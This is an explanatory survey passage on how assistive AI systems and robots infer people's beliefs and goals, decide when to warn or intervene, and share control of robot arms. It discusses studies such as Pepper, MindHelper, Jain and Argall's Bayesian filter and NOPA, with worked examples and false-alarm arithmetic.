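The method assumes that the agent knows where everything is, sees every action and knows exactly what the person believes. Home sensors often do not track objects and actions accurately enough, as the simulations with Helen's kitchen showed. The person's beliefs are even harder to know, because no sensor can detect whether someone has noticed the oil.

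A wrong guess about whether the person knows of the hazard can change the agent's decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the person at (4,5) has already seen the oil, in which case they will go to the left-hand oven. If they have not seen it, they are equally likely to go either way. The probability of failure is then 25% instead of 50%. With $r = 10$ the agent should still warn them, but with $r = 3$ it should now stay silent, because 25% is below the 33% threshold at the door.

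*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that estimates a person's beliefs instead of receiving them from the designer. The robot keeps one map of where objects are and another that estimates where the person believes they are. If an object on the first map is too far from anything of the same kind on the second, the robot treats the person as unaware of it. A language model then selects which of these objects matter for the person's current activity. Selecting them this way is faster than searching through combinations of facts, but it does not guarantee that the chosen facts rule out every failing plan.

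The agent can also prepare for several possible beliefs at once. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a search for one set of corrections that works for every model the person might have. In the kitchen, the agent would mention the oil unless it was sure the person knew about it. Some people would then hear about a spill they had already seen, but this is a minor inconvenience if the warning is short.

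Caglar and Sreedharan's experiments had no human participants, so the costs in the warning rule are guesses about how people react. Caglar leaves it to future work to find out when people want a warning and how much information they want in it.

A recent experiment on a different task suggests that adapting warnings to what a person knows does help. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, asked 114 people to watch 24 changing numbers from four delivery drones and click on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Participants first received a briefing on either most of the problems or only a few. One voice assistant announced the problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other took the briefing into account. If a participant already expected drone 3's battery to fail, it said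 only "battery low" and used the time saved to announce something else.

Participants with the adaptive assistant detected more problems, and sooner. They understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones and did not report greater mental demand. Those who knew the least benefited most, although the model behind the assistant had predicted the largest benefit for people who already knew the most. The assistant told the participants who knew the least about more of the problems missing from their briefing.

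That result favours an agent that focuses on what the person does not know, as Caglar and Sreedharan's does. But Das and colleagues controlled what participants knew through the briefings, so the assistant had much better information about their beliefs than a kitchen agent would. The alerts also concerned problems that the participants had agreed to look for. Someone walking to the oven has not asked for help, and may be less patient with a warning about oil in a room they did not plan to enter.

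## Deciding when a mistake calls for intervention

Caglar and Sreedharan's agent uses a planner to estimate how likely a person's plan is to fail. Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts (2022), in *Models of Intervention*, instead train a program on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. The program must either allow or interrupt each action a person is about to take. They call this task the intervention problem.

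The desirable state $d$ is the person's goal, and the undesirable state $u$ is an outcome they would avoid if they knew about it. The observer knows both states, but the person knows only $d$ and may reach $u$ unintentionally while pursuing $d$.

### Why recognising the goal is not enough

Weerawardhana and colleagues give the example of a person who walks across a grid from W1 to Z3 and cannot see a pit at Y3.

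```
       W  X  Y  Z
  3    .  .  P  G      P  pit
  2    .  .  .  .      G  goal
  1    S  .  .  .      S  start
```

Several routes to Z3 are equally short, and some cross the pit. Suppose the observer uses Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference method, with the pit and Z3 as the two candidate goals. The person walks to X1, Y1 and then Y2. These moves are part of a shortest route to each goal, but each goal also has an equally short route without them, so both cost differences are 0 at every step. With equal priors, the observer gives each goal a probability of 50% until the person falls in.

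More realistic priors make the problem worse. Nobody wants to fall into a pit, so the prior probability of that goal should be close to 0, and Bayes' rule keeps the posterior close to 0. The observer would correctly infer that the person doesn't want to fall in, but would never warn them about the pit.

Whether to intervene depends on whether the person will reach the desired state $d$ safely or by way of the undesired state $u$. Caglar and Sreedharan make this distinction by adding failure to the candidate goals. Weerawardhana and colleagues train a classifier to flag actions that bring about $u$ immediately and actions that begin a sequence leading to both $u$ and $d$. The second kind is less urgent, and flagging it gives the person more time to change course.

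### Measuring the plans that remain

For each proposed action, the program builds a tree of what could happen next and calculates five features:

- the average probability of the paths that reach $u$, called the risk
- the average probability of the paths that reach $d$ safely
- the average number of actions before $u$
- the average number of actions before $d$ on the safe paths
- the share of the landmarks for $u$ that already hold

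In one example, a person is stacking lettered blocks to spell TAD while a rival tries to turn the word into BAD. After the person picks up the A, one of the tree's six paths ends in BAD. That path has a probability of 0.08 and reaches BAD after three actions, and 4 of the 10 landmarks for BAD already hold.

The probabilities are crude because the program treats every available action as equally likely, so someone making tea would be as likely to pick up a frying pan as the kettle. The risk is also an average over the paths to BAD. If a second path also had a probability of 0.08, the chance of ending up in BAD would double to 0.16, but the risk would still be 0.08. The classifier can partly make up for this with the other features.

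Because the tree can become very large, Weerawardhana and colleagues also tried a version without it. A planner produces one sample of up to 50 plans for $u$ and another for $d$, and the program measures how closely the person's behaviour resembles each sample.

They trained four standard classifiers (naive Bayes, logistic regression, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method) on 20 problems. Naive Bayes treats each feature as separate evidence. The table shows its F1 scores on three sets of new problems, alongside those of the cost-difference method with a fast planner.

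| Task | Naive Bayes, full tree | Naive Bayes, sampled plans | Cost-difference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, with harm at the next action | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Blocks, with harm that develops over several actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid with locked squares and traps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13–0.23 |
| Ferry that must avoid one port | 1.00 | 0.02–0.34 | 0.15–0.22 |

The cost-difference method works well when harm develops slowly, because the safe and unsafe plans then differ early on. It scored low on the other tasks partly because Weerawardhana and colleagues deliberately chose goals for them that are hard to tell apart with such methods.

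The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look because the distance feature almost reveals the answer. If an action brings about $u$ immediately, no further actions are needed to reach $u$. The observer needs a complete model and must see every action to calculate that distance. It is still fast enough for some live uses, taking between 0.06 and 6 seconds per action with the full tree.

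### Students and a forbidden vehicle

To test the approach on people, Weerawardhana and colleagues used Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars and trucks around a 6-by-6 grid to clear a path for one car to leave. In each puzzle, one other vehicle was forbidden. Players knew this, and knew they could solve the puzzle without moving that vehicle, but they did not know which one it was. Nothing on the screen indicated when they had moved it.

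Each of 136 students played one of ten puzzles, and 66 of them moved the forbidden vehicle. Because a planner predicts people's next moves poorly, the program used features of the moves so far, such as how often a player had freed space around the forbidden vehicle or undone their previous move.

Weerawardhana and colleagues trained classifiers on 70% of the players and tested them on the rest. The best one, logistic regression, had an F1 score of 0.93, whether it predicted one, two or three moves before the player touched the forbidden vehicle. The cost-difference method scored between 0.61 and 0.67. With equal priors and one move to go, it missed 44% of the players who were about to make the mistake.

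Much of the classifier's accuracy may come from the puzzles instead of the players' behaviour. Nobody moved the forbidden vehicle in three of the ten puzzles, and everybody did in two others. A program that ignored the moves and predicted that each player would do what most people did in that puzzle would have an F1 score of 0.87 across all 136 players. That program would know the results in advance, but the classifier could have learned some of the same pattern, because features such as the free space around certain vehicles also differ between puzzles. With about 41 players in the test, the gap between 0.87 and 0.93 amounts to two or three people.

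The test also used one record per player for each prediction, whereas a live assistant would have to decide after every move. The players who never touched the forbidden vehicle made between 9 and 158 moves, and each move could trigger a false alarm.

### A robot that corrects a false belief

Weerawardhana and colleagues leave open what the observer should do after deciding to intervene. *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Hari and colleagues, 2022) addresses this question with Pepper, a wheeled robot with a humanlike upper body. "Theory of mind" is the ability to reason about what others believe and want.

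In one kitchen example, Alice puts a bowl in a cabinet and leaves, and Bob then moves it. The robot, Pepper, records both where the bowl is and where Alice thinks it is. It assumes that people learn about an action only if they are in the room when it happens.

| Event | Where the bowl is | Where Alice thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the bowl in cabinet 1 and leaves | Cabinet 1 | Cabinet 1 |
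| Bob moves it to cabinet 2 and leaves | Cabinet 2 | Cabinet 1 |
| Alice returns and takes a can of soup | Cabinet 2 | Cabinet 1 |

When Alice takes the soup, Pepper compares the costs of plans and infers that she wants to make soup. It plans with her beliefs and predicts that she will look for the bowl in cabinet 1. It then plans with its own beliefs and finds that taking the bowl from cabinet 2 would work.

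Pepper now looks for a way to bring its own beliefs and Alice's into agreement about both plans. Let $V(\pi)$ mean that plan $\pi$ would work, $B_R$ that the robot believes something, and $B_A$ that Alice does. For each plan, the robot needs to make this true:

$$\big(B_R V(\pi) \wedge B_R B_A V(\pi)\big) \vee \big(B_R \neg V(\pi) \wedge B_R B_A \neg V(\pi)\big)$$

The robot, Pepper, must believe either that the plan will work and Alice knows it will, or that the plan will fail and Alice knows it will. Neither is currently true of Alice's plan to look in cabinet 1, because Pepper expects it to fail and Alice expects it to work.

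Pepper and Alice can agree about which plans will work without Alice getting any help. According to *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind (Technical Appendix)*, Pepper could satisfy the formula by telling Alice that the bowl is not in cabinet 1 and then hiding it somewhere else. Both would then agree that neither plan works, and Alice would still have no bowl. The program therefore also requires at least one plan that Pepper believes will work and thinks Alice also believes will work. That leaves Pepper with two sensible options, which are to tell Alice that the bowl is in cabinet 2 or to move it back to cabinet 1.

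### Telling or acting

*Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, presents a method for choosing between talking to the person and changing the environment. A planner searches for the shortest sequence of robot actions that meets the requirements. In tests on simulated tasks such as fetching medical kits, it selected talking in 74% of cases. Talking took two or three actions on average, whereas changing the environment took five to eight.

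The 74% is weak evidence of when people would prefer a robot to talk. As Shvo and colleagues acknowledge, it reflects their decision to model most messages as a single action. In the bowl example, Pepper talked because its designers allowed it to do nothing else. The number of actions is also a poor measure of how much a robot's help disturbs someone, since a spoken sentence interrupts them and quietly moving a bowl may not. A designer could correct for this by weighting each action by how disruptive it is.

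Pepper did act in two other filmed scenes. In one, Alice is on the phone with her back to her charger when Bob takes it, and Pepper fetches a spare. In the other, a woman is about to tell a colleague about a surprise party, unaware that the guest of honour is just outside the room, so Pepper closes the door. Waiting for the mistake would be too late, as with the one-way door in Caglar and Sreedharan's kitchen, because the guest would already have heard the secret.

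### What people thought of the help

Participants rated videos of Pepper in the bowl, charger and party scenes. The reported statistics imply 80 participants. Some saw the version that reasons about beliefs, and others saw one with weaker reasoning. Participants rated the belief-reasoning version significantly more helpful in all three scenes.

If we pick one participant from each group at random and count ties as half, the one who saw the belief-reasoning robot would give the higher helpfulness rating 86% of the time in the kitchen scenario, 80% in the charger scenario and 78% in the party scenario.

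However, these participants judged a film and received no help from the robot. The team programmed Pepper's arm movements in advance, paused the recording to put the charger in its hand, closed the door themselves and supplied its voice. The reasoning ran live, in under a second per cycle, but only because the team had simplified the scenes. On larger simulated tasks, the search for a way to help took up to five minutes.

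Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith tested the messages more directly, with 40 people recruited online to play members of an emergency team. The instructions gave them false information, for example that the supply tent was at the east end of the base when it was at the west end. None of the 40 made a workable plan before the virtual assistant corrected the mistake, and all of them did afterwards. The share who correctly predicted a teammate's plan in a second scenario rose from 5% to 95%. This shows that a short, relevant correction can be enough, but not that an assistant can find the false belief, since the researchers had created it.

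### Staying silent until a belief causes trouble

*MindPower*, an earlier benchmark, tests whether AI models can identify such beliefs on their own. Its 590 examples are essentially short household videos with written labels. Some show a person with a false belief, and others show a person with an unstated goal, such as finding an object. The model is given the whole video before it proposes what a robot should do.

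A robot in a home cannot wait for the end of the video. *MindHelper* therefore moves these tasks into simulated homes, where the robot watches events as they happen and can step in at any time. It should stay silent unless a false belief or unstated goal stops the person from making progress. The benchmark measures this with two rates:

- **Precise intervention:** of the episodes where the person needs help, the share in which the robot steps in during the right period.
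- **Precise silence:** of the episodes where the person needs no help, the share in which the robot stays silent throughout.

Task accuracy, a separate measure, is the share of episodes in which people who watch the recordings judge that the robot's actions completed the task.

| System | Precise intervention | Precise silence | Average of the two | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 67.81% | 14.36% |
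| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 55.05% | 3.80% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 53.16% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.61% | 43.31% | 2.25% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 50.00% | 0% |

The benchmark's creators built MindClaw. The paper's abstract gives MindClaw's precise intervention rate as 36.63%, but only the 35.71% in the results table fits the reported average. The other systems are general models prompted directly, and none exceeded 12.05% for precise intervention or 3.80% for task accuracy.

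The average makes inactive systems look better than they are. OneThinker never intervened and still scored 50%, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes intervened when nobody needed help. The two rates are more useful for evaluating an assistant when reported separately.

MindClaw does better largely because it keeps a table of where each object is and where each person believes it is, much as Pepper does. At each step, a component called the trigger decides whether to update the table, reason about the person, act or do nothing. Without the table, task accuracy dropped to zero, and the trigger failed to start an action in 76% of the cases that required one. Even with the table, MindClaw missed nearly two thirds of the moments when someone needed help.

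### Why most warnings can be wrong

MindClaw's caution has an advantage when the events it looks for are rare. Suppose that 1% of kitchen episodes are dangerous. A detector catches 95% of them and gives a false alarm in 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 are dangerous, and the detector warns in 95 of those. It also warns in 495 of the 9,900 safe episodes. The probability that a warning is right is therefore

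$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%$$

If one episode in 100 is dangerous and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both dangerous and safe episodes, only about one warning in six will be right. A household with 20 episodes a day will hear about one false alarm a day and one justified warning every five days. If only one episode in 1,000 is dangerous, fewer than 2% of the warnings will be right.

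The most effective remedy is to reduce false alarms. If 1% of episodes are dangerous, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of just under 1% for half of its warnings to be right, and about 0.1% for 90% of them to be right. Requiring two detectors to agree would also help. If their errors were independent, 78% of the joint warnings would be right and the pair would still catch 90% of the dangers, but two programs that use the same camera will often make the same mistake.

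The false-alarm rate also has to apply to the whole episode. A detector that decides after each of 20 actions, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, will give at least one false alarm in 64% of safe episodes.

The next table applies the 1% danger rate to three systems from the benchmark, on the untested assumption that they would detect dangers as well as they detect a need for help.

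| System | Dangers caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| MindClaw | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 49 | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12 | 567 | 2% |

### Weighing false alarms against injuries

A detector whose warnings are usually wrong can still be worth having. The one in the example gives 590 warnings to catch 95 dangers, or about six warnings for each. If catching a danger always prevents an injury, the detector is worthwhile as long as an injury is more than about six times as bad as a warning, and a burn or a broken hip is surely much worse than that.

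The example detector prevents 59 more injuries than MindClaw but gives 544 more warnings, so it is better if an injury is more than about nine times as bad as a warning. For a misplaced bowl, which wastes only a little time, MindClaw makes more sense because it warns less often.

This calculation assumes that people keep acting on the warnings. Weerawardhana and colleagues warn that frustrated users may turn off an assistant that gives many false alarms. People may also leave it on and ignore it. If they always act on MindClaw's warnings, they must act on at least 38% of the example detector's justified warnings for the detector to prevent as many injuries as MindClaw. Someone who has learned that five out of six of the detector's warnings are wrong might well act on fewer.

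Unnecessary help can also reduce people's independence, which is why Wang and Hoey wanted their assistant to be unobtrusive. A person with dementia who is slow to find the soap may find it without a prompt, and constant prompting could take away the chance to try. *Initiative in Robot Assistance* compares robots that help on request, when they detect a need, or whenever they can. Help on request leaves the person in control, but people cannot ask for help with a hazard they have not noticed.

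The assistant can therefore use different thresholds for different mistakes, and wait longer over a misplaced bowl than over oil on the floor.

The robot may also be able to remove the hazard without interrupting anyone. A robot that mops up the spilled oil does not need to know where the person is going or whether they have seen the spill, so a wrong guess about either does the person no harm. But this requires a robot with capable hands. Pepper, which needed someone to put the charger in its hand, would have to give a warning instead.

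## Inferring which object a person wants from how they steer a robot arm

In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person steers the robot, and the robot adds movements of its own to make the task easier. The typical user has a motor impairment, for example after a spinal cord injury, and operates a robot arm to fetch objects or prepare food. If a cup and a bowl stand side by side, the robot has to infer which one the person wants, mainly from how they steer.

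Steering the arm without help is laborious. The hand can move in three dimensions and turn in three more, but a three-axis joystick controls only some of these at a time, so the user has to keep switching between at least three control modes. People who cannot use a joystick may have a sip-and-puff interface, a tube they suck or blow on, which controls one dimension at a time and so needs six modes. Jain (2019) points out the paradox in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* that people with the most severe impairments have the hardest time operating the machines meant to help them.

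### A filter that lets the goal change

Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, infer the object with a recursive Bayesian filter, which updates its previous belief whenever a new observation arrives. The person's goal $g$ is hidden. The robot observes the distance $d$ from its hand to each object and the person's command $u$. Its new belief is

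$$b_t(g) \propto P(d_t \mid g)\,P(u_t \mid g)\sum_{g'} P(g \mid g')\,b_{t-1}(g')$$

The sum allows for the person changing goals since the last update. With $n$ objects, the filter assumes that the person keeps their goal with probability $1-\Delta$ and switches to each other object with probability $\Delta/(n-1)$. Jain and Argall set $\Delta$ to 0.1. It makes more sense to think of $\Delta$ as setting how fast old evidence fades than as the rate at which people change goals. If the filter updated ten times a second, a value of 0.1 would mean only a 35% chance of keeping one goal for a whole second.

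The two likelihoods are

$$P(d \mid g) \propto e^{-\kappa d_g} \qquad P(u \mid g) \propto e^{-\beta \varphi_g}$$

where $\varphi_g$ is the angle between the person's command and the movement the robot itself would make to reach $g$. (The published formula omits the second minus sign, without which steering away from an object would make it more probable.) The steering term is the noisy-rational model applied to a joystick, and $\beta$ is what Jain and Argall call adjustable rationality. Suppose that a command points 40° closer to the cup than to the bowl. With $\beta = 0.045$, the value they fitted to data from a pilot experiment, this multiplies the odds in favour of the cup by 6, if the angle is in degrees. For someone with a tremor, a lower value such as 0.02 might be more suitable, and the odds would then only double.

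### Two movements over a table

Suppose a person wants a cup, a bowl or a bottle, each equally likely at first. The person steers the arm into the gap between the cup and the bowl, then turns towards the cup. The table uses Jain and Argall's settings, with distances in metres and $\kappa = 0.5$, half of the arm's one-metre reach. It represents the robot's own route to each object as a straight line.

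| Object | First movement: distance, angle | Belief | After allowing for a change of mind | Second movement: distance, angle | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.50 m, 20° | 47.6% | 45.5% | 0.41 m, 5° | 85.6% |
| Bowl | 0.50 m, 20° | 47.6% | 45.5% | 0.41 m, 45° | 14.2% |
| Bottle | 0.60 m, 70° | 4.8% | 9.1% | 0.57 m, 100° | 0.2% |

For the cup, the second update multiplies 0.455 by $e^{-0.5 \times 0.41}$ for distance and $e^{-0.045 \times 5}$ for steering, which gives 0.296. The same calculation gives 0.049 for the bowl and 0.001 for the bottle, and dividing each of the three values by their sum gives the last column. Almost all of the change comes from the steering. Being 16 centimetres further away lowers the bottle's likelihood by only 8%.

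The robot's confidence $C$ is the difference between the two highest probabilities, and it determines how much the robot contributes to the arm's movement:

$$u_{\text{arm}} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{person}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

The robot's share $\alpha$ is 0 up to a confidence of 30% and reaches its maximum of 70% at a confidence of 90%. After the ambiguous movement, the cup and the bowl are tied, so the robot does nothing, although moving forward would help with either. After the turn, its confidence is 71%. With a straight line between the two limits, its share is then 48%. (The published formula for this middle range would exceed the 70% maximum.)

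Allowing for a change of mind matters most when the filter already gives one object a very high probability. If the cup is at 100% and the person then steers towards the bowl, in a direction 40° from the cup's, the first movement raises the bowl's probability from 0% to 25% and the second raises it to 70%, leaving out distance and the bottle. If the filter assumed a fixed goal, it would take twenty movements towards the bowl to cancel out twenty towards the cup.

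The real robot reacts more slowly because it averages the person's commands over two seconds to smooth out jerks. Successive observations therefore share most of their data, but the filter treats each one as new evidence. As with the stuck tap sensor, this probably makes the filter too confident.

### Can people tell where the arm is going?

Jain and Argall first measured how hard the problem is for people. Twelve participants without impairments watched the arm replay 30 movements that an expert had recorded with a joystick. The scenes contained two to four objects, and in eight of the movements the expert switched to a different object on the way. Participants named the object they thought the arm was heading for, or said they were not sure.

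People were right more often than they were wrong, but they were unsure much of the time. The full filter was right more of the time than they were. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because it uses the joystick commands while the participants saw only the arm. Their answers also counted as "unsure" until they had spoken and an experimenter had pressed a button. Jain and Argall conclude from the result that an assistant should express doubt as people do, because help towards the wrong object is often worse than no help.

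### Thirty people with joysticks and sip-and-puff tubes

The 2018 paper also tested the filter while twelve novices steered the arm with a joystick. Jain's larger study added people with impairments and the sip-and-puff interface. It had 24 participants without motor impairments and 6 with them: four with spinal cord injuries, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy. Half of each group used the joystick and half used sip-and-puff. Everyone fetched objects in three tasks and did some pouring and placing in a fourth, and in one extra trial per task they deliberately changed their goal. Four methods inferred the goal as they steered:

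- **Nearest object:** confidence in an object depends only on how close the hand is to it now.
- **Route comparison:** the robot favours the object for which the route so far is the smallest detour, as measured by Masters and Sardina's $\Delta_1$.
- **Distance filter:** Jain and Argall's filter without the steering term.
- **Full filter:** distance and steering together, with $\beta$ fitted to each participant in a training task.

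The nearest-object method usually had low confidence in its prediction until the hand had almost arrived, and it did significantly worse than the others in nearly every condition. Route comparison did best when people kept to one goal, and its confidence rose early. When people changed their minds, the full filter did best, while route comparison often kept high confidence in the old goal. Its formula makes it slow to switch. In the example above, where the cup and the bowl start at equal distances, route comparison would not switch from the cup to the bowl until the hand was nearer to the bowl, however clearly the person was steering away from the cup.

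Jain scored the probabilities by log-loss, which penalises a method for giving the true goal a low probability. The loss is 0.11 if the method gives the true goal 90%, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%. After a change of goal, the full filter had a significantly lower loss than route comparison for participants without impairments on both interfaces, and for participants with impairments who used sip-and-puff. For the three participants with impairments who used the joystick, the filter's loss was also lower, but not significantly.

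For the participants with impairments, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick than from sip-and-puff. Jain had expected the opposite, since sip-and-puff conveys so little information at a time. Limited hand movement or tremor may have made the joystick signals noisier, but with three people per interface, the difference could also be due to which people used each one.

Using a participant's own fitted $\beta$ gave significantly lower log-loss than using other people's. The fitted values were also higher for joystick users, which Jain takes to mean that they could act more rationally. But the interface itself may explain the difference. Someone who can move the arm along only one axis at a time has to reach a diagonal target by going sideways and then forward, so each command is 45° off the direct path even if they make no mistake.

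A low $\beta$ reduces the weight the filter gives to every command, without identifying which one was accidental. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) argues that the robot should instead infer and respond to the command the person meant to give.

### Did the help make people faster?

In both studies, participants finished significantly faster and switched modes less often with help than without it, whichever interface they used and whether or not they had impairments. Participants without impairments also finished significantly faster with the full filter than with the distance filter. Participants rated the two filters on a scale from 1 to 7. Jain describes 7 as strong disagreement but treats high scores as favourable, so the description is probably reversed.

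| Statement and interface | No impairment: distance filter | No impairment: full filter | Impairment: distance filter | Impairment: full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot inferred the right goal, joystick | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Robot inferred the right goal, sip-and-puff | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Help was useful, joystick | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Help was useful, sip-and-puff | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

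Practice may account for part of the gain in speed. Participants were new to the arm and did every task without help before doing any with help. In the 2018 study, they also appear to have used the distance filter before the full one. A study that varied the order could separate the effect of the help from that of practice.

### When the robot pulls towards the wrong object

At its maximum share of 70%, the robot can overpower the person. If the robot pulls towards the cup and the person pushes directly away from it, both at full speed, the arm still moves towards the cup at 40% of full speed. This brings the hand closer to the cup, which the filter treats as evidence that the person wants it. The steering term can correct this mistake, but the distance filter uses no other evidence.

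If the object a person wants is missing from the robot's list, the robot can't infer it from any amount of steering. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* by placing the object participants wanted between two that the robot knew about. The robot was always confident in one of the known objects, and participants did significantly better without its help. One participant, watching it alternate between the two, said that it was "stuck in an infinite loop". *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a similar deadlock, in which a person steers towards a drawer while the robot keeps trying to reach a notepad.

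A robot arm can move smoothly even when its help is wrong. In a pouring task in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), a robot forced participants towards the wrong goal and kept them from pouring. Its path could still be smooth because the robot gave little weight to the participants' less steady commands.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the list of possible goals change. A language model repeatedly proposes goals from a description of the scene, such as putting food in the oven once the person has opened it. It stops when at most 5% of its proposals are ones it has made only once. By then the model has run out of new goals to propose, but the person's goal may still be missing. The robot therefore gives up control if the person's command points more than 90° away from the movement for every proposed goal. That rule would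 not have helped in Belsare and colleagues' test, where steering towards the middle object also meant steering roughly towards its neighbours.

Fu and colleagues also limit the robot to a 10% share of control, and only when it assigns a goal a probability above 80%, so the person can always override it. Twelve people from a university campus succeeded about as often with this system as with plain joystick control and took about as long, but they spent less of that time steering, and 11 of them preferred it. Some complained that a competing system, which takes over the whole task once the person confirms its guess, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

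People could correct the robot sooner if they knew what it had inferred. An arm that takes the shortest path towards a tissue may look as though it is heading for a nearby cup, so the user may keep steering when the robot has guessed correctly or notice a wrong guess too late. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that exaggerates its motion, choosing movements that bring it closer to the tissue and would be unlikely if the cup were the goal. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, participants understood the robot's guess better and controlled the robot with less effort.

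Some designs don't let users change their minds. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), the joystick first selects a cup and then, once the robot is confident, controls how the arm approaches it. Simulated users who changed their minds after that point had no command that would take the arm to the other cup. Training the robot to keep such commands available solved the problem. More smoothing makes the robot slower to adapt to a change of mind, as *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) notes, while too little makes the robot respond to every twitch of the joystick.

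### Changing recipes halfway through

When someone steering a robot arm switches from the cup to the bowl, their earlier movements don't help with the new goal, but a cook who gives up on a salad and makes a stew can still use the vegetables they have chopped. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *I've Changed My Mind* that Jain and Argall's filter handles switches like the cook's badly because it relies on recent actions and cannot work out which earlier ones still count.

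The robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. If a new action fits none of these subsets, the robot infers that the person has changed their mind. It then drops past actions, starting with those that occur in the fewest recipes, until the remaining actions and the new one fit a single recipe. It therefore tends to keep actions like chopping vegetables and drop ones like making a salad dressing.

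The robot also tries to make the person's next action informative by doing the steps that many of the remaining recipes need, such as fetching a bowl. Nobody can repeat an action in this setup, so the person is left with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, which gives 870 ordered pairs of an old and a new goal. The simulated person and the robot took turns, and a run without mistakes took 28.7 steps on average. One type of simulated person never changed goal, another changed once, and a third changed once and had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step.

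When the person kept to one goal, the new method and Jain and Argall's filter both stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through. When the person switched goals, the new method found the new goal sooner, was right more of the time and wasted fewer steps. It still did better when the person also made mistakes. This is a hard test because a mistake and a change of goal can look alike, and a person who takes about 14 steps will make one or two mistakes and only one real change.

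The experiment does not show which part of the method caused the improvement. The new robot interprets past actions differently and also prompts the person to take more revealing ones, whereas Jain and Argall's filter only infers from the actions it observes. Ghose and colleagues also had to adapt the filter, which was designed for a continuous stream of joystick commands, to a few discrete cooking steps.

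The only trial with a real robot had one participant, one of the researchers. The participant started making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait. The new method recognised the switch when the participant put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, and the robot then fetched oatmeal. Jain and Argall's filter recognised it only at the last step. A recipe counted as recognised if it was among the robot's top three guesses.

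In all of these trials, the robot knew every recipe, saw every action without error, and took 2 to 5 seconds to choose each of its own actions. The simulated people also never returned to their first recipe after abandoning it. By contrast, the person in Wang and Hoey's test who washes their hands while the kettle heats still intends to make coffee. A robot that treated the hand-washing as a change of goal might stop helping with the coffee.

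## Helping before the goal is certain

A helper that waits until a person's goal is certain may start after most of the work is done. Someone who picks up a fork might be setting a table for one person or for three, in the kitchen or the living room. They will need a plate in each case, so the helper can fetch one before the number of people or the room is clear.

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes a helper that works this way in simulated apartments. The person's tasks include setting a table, loading a dishwasher and stocking a fridge. Each combination of objects, quantities and places counts as a separate goal, which makes 661 possible goals. The helper sees the whole apartment and everything the person does, but nobody tells it the goal.

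### Proposing goals and discarding them

NOPA uses a neural network to propose 20 likely goals, because planning for all 661 after every action would be slow. The network was trained on 6,000 recordings of a simulated person working alone, and it makes its guesses by comparing the apartment at the start with the apartment now. For each guess, a planner simulates the person's next 15 steps. If the person does something that isn't in the simulated plan, the program discards that guess. When no guesses remain, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 more.

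In one example, the person walks towards the dishwasher, and the program discards guesses about apples and salmon, which are elsewhere. At step 8 the person takes out a fork. Nearly all the remaining guesses involve setting a table for at least one person, so the helper goes to get a plate. Two steps later the person heads for the kitchen table, which shows the helper where to set the places. As the person collects more items, the helper works out that there are three places to set.

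This filter is stricter than the noisy-rational model because a single detour can eliminate the true goal. The network may propose that goal again in the next round, but it bases its proposals on what has changed in the apartment, so a walk in which the person moved nothing does not affect them.

### Help that suits several goals

The helper chooses among small subgoals, such as "plate on the kitchen table" or "plate in the person's hand". With the weights that Puig and colleagues used, the value of a subgoal $e$ is

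$$V(e) = p(e)\,\max(L_M - L_H,\,0) - L_H - 5\,\Delta D$$

Here $p(e)$ is the share of the remaining guesses that include the subgoal, $L_M$ is the number of steps the person would take to reach it, and $L_H$ is the number the helper would take. $\Delta D$ is how much further the apartment would be from its original state once the subgoal is reached.

Suppose every guess includes a plate, but the plate goes on the kitchen table in half of them and on the coffee table in the other half. The step counts below are invented, and moving one object counts as a change of 1.

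| Possible help | Probability of being needed | Person's steps | Helper's steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the plate to the person | 100% | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Put it on the kitchen table | 50% | 25 | 7 | −3 |
| Leave it in the cupboard | – | – | 0 | 0 |

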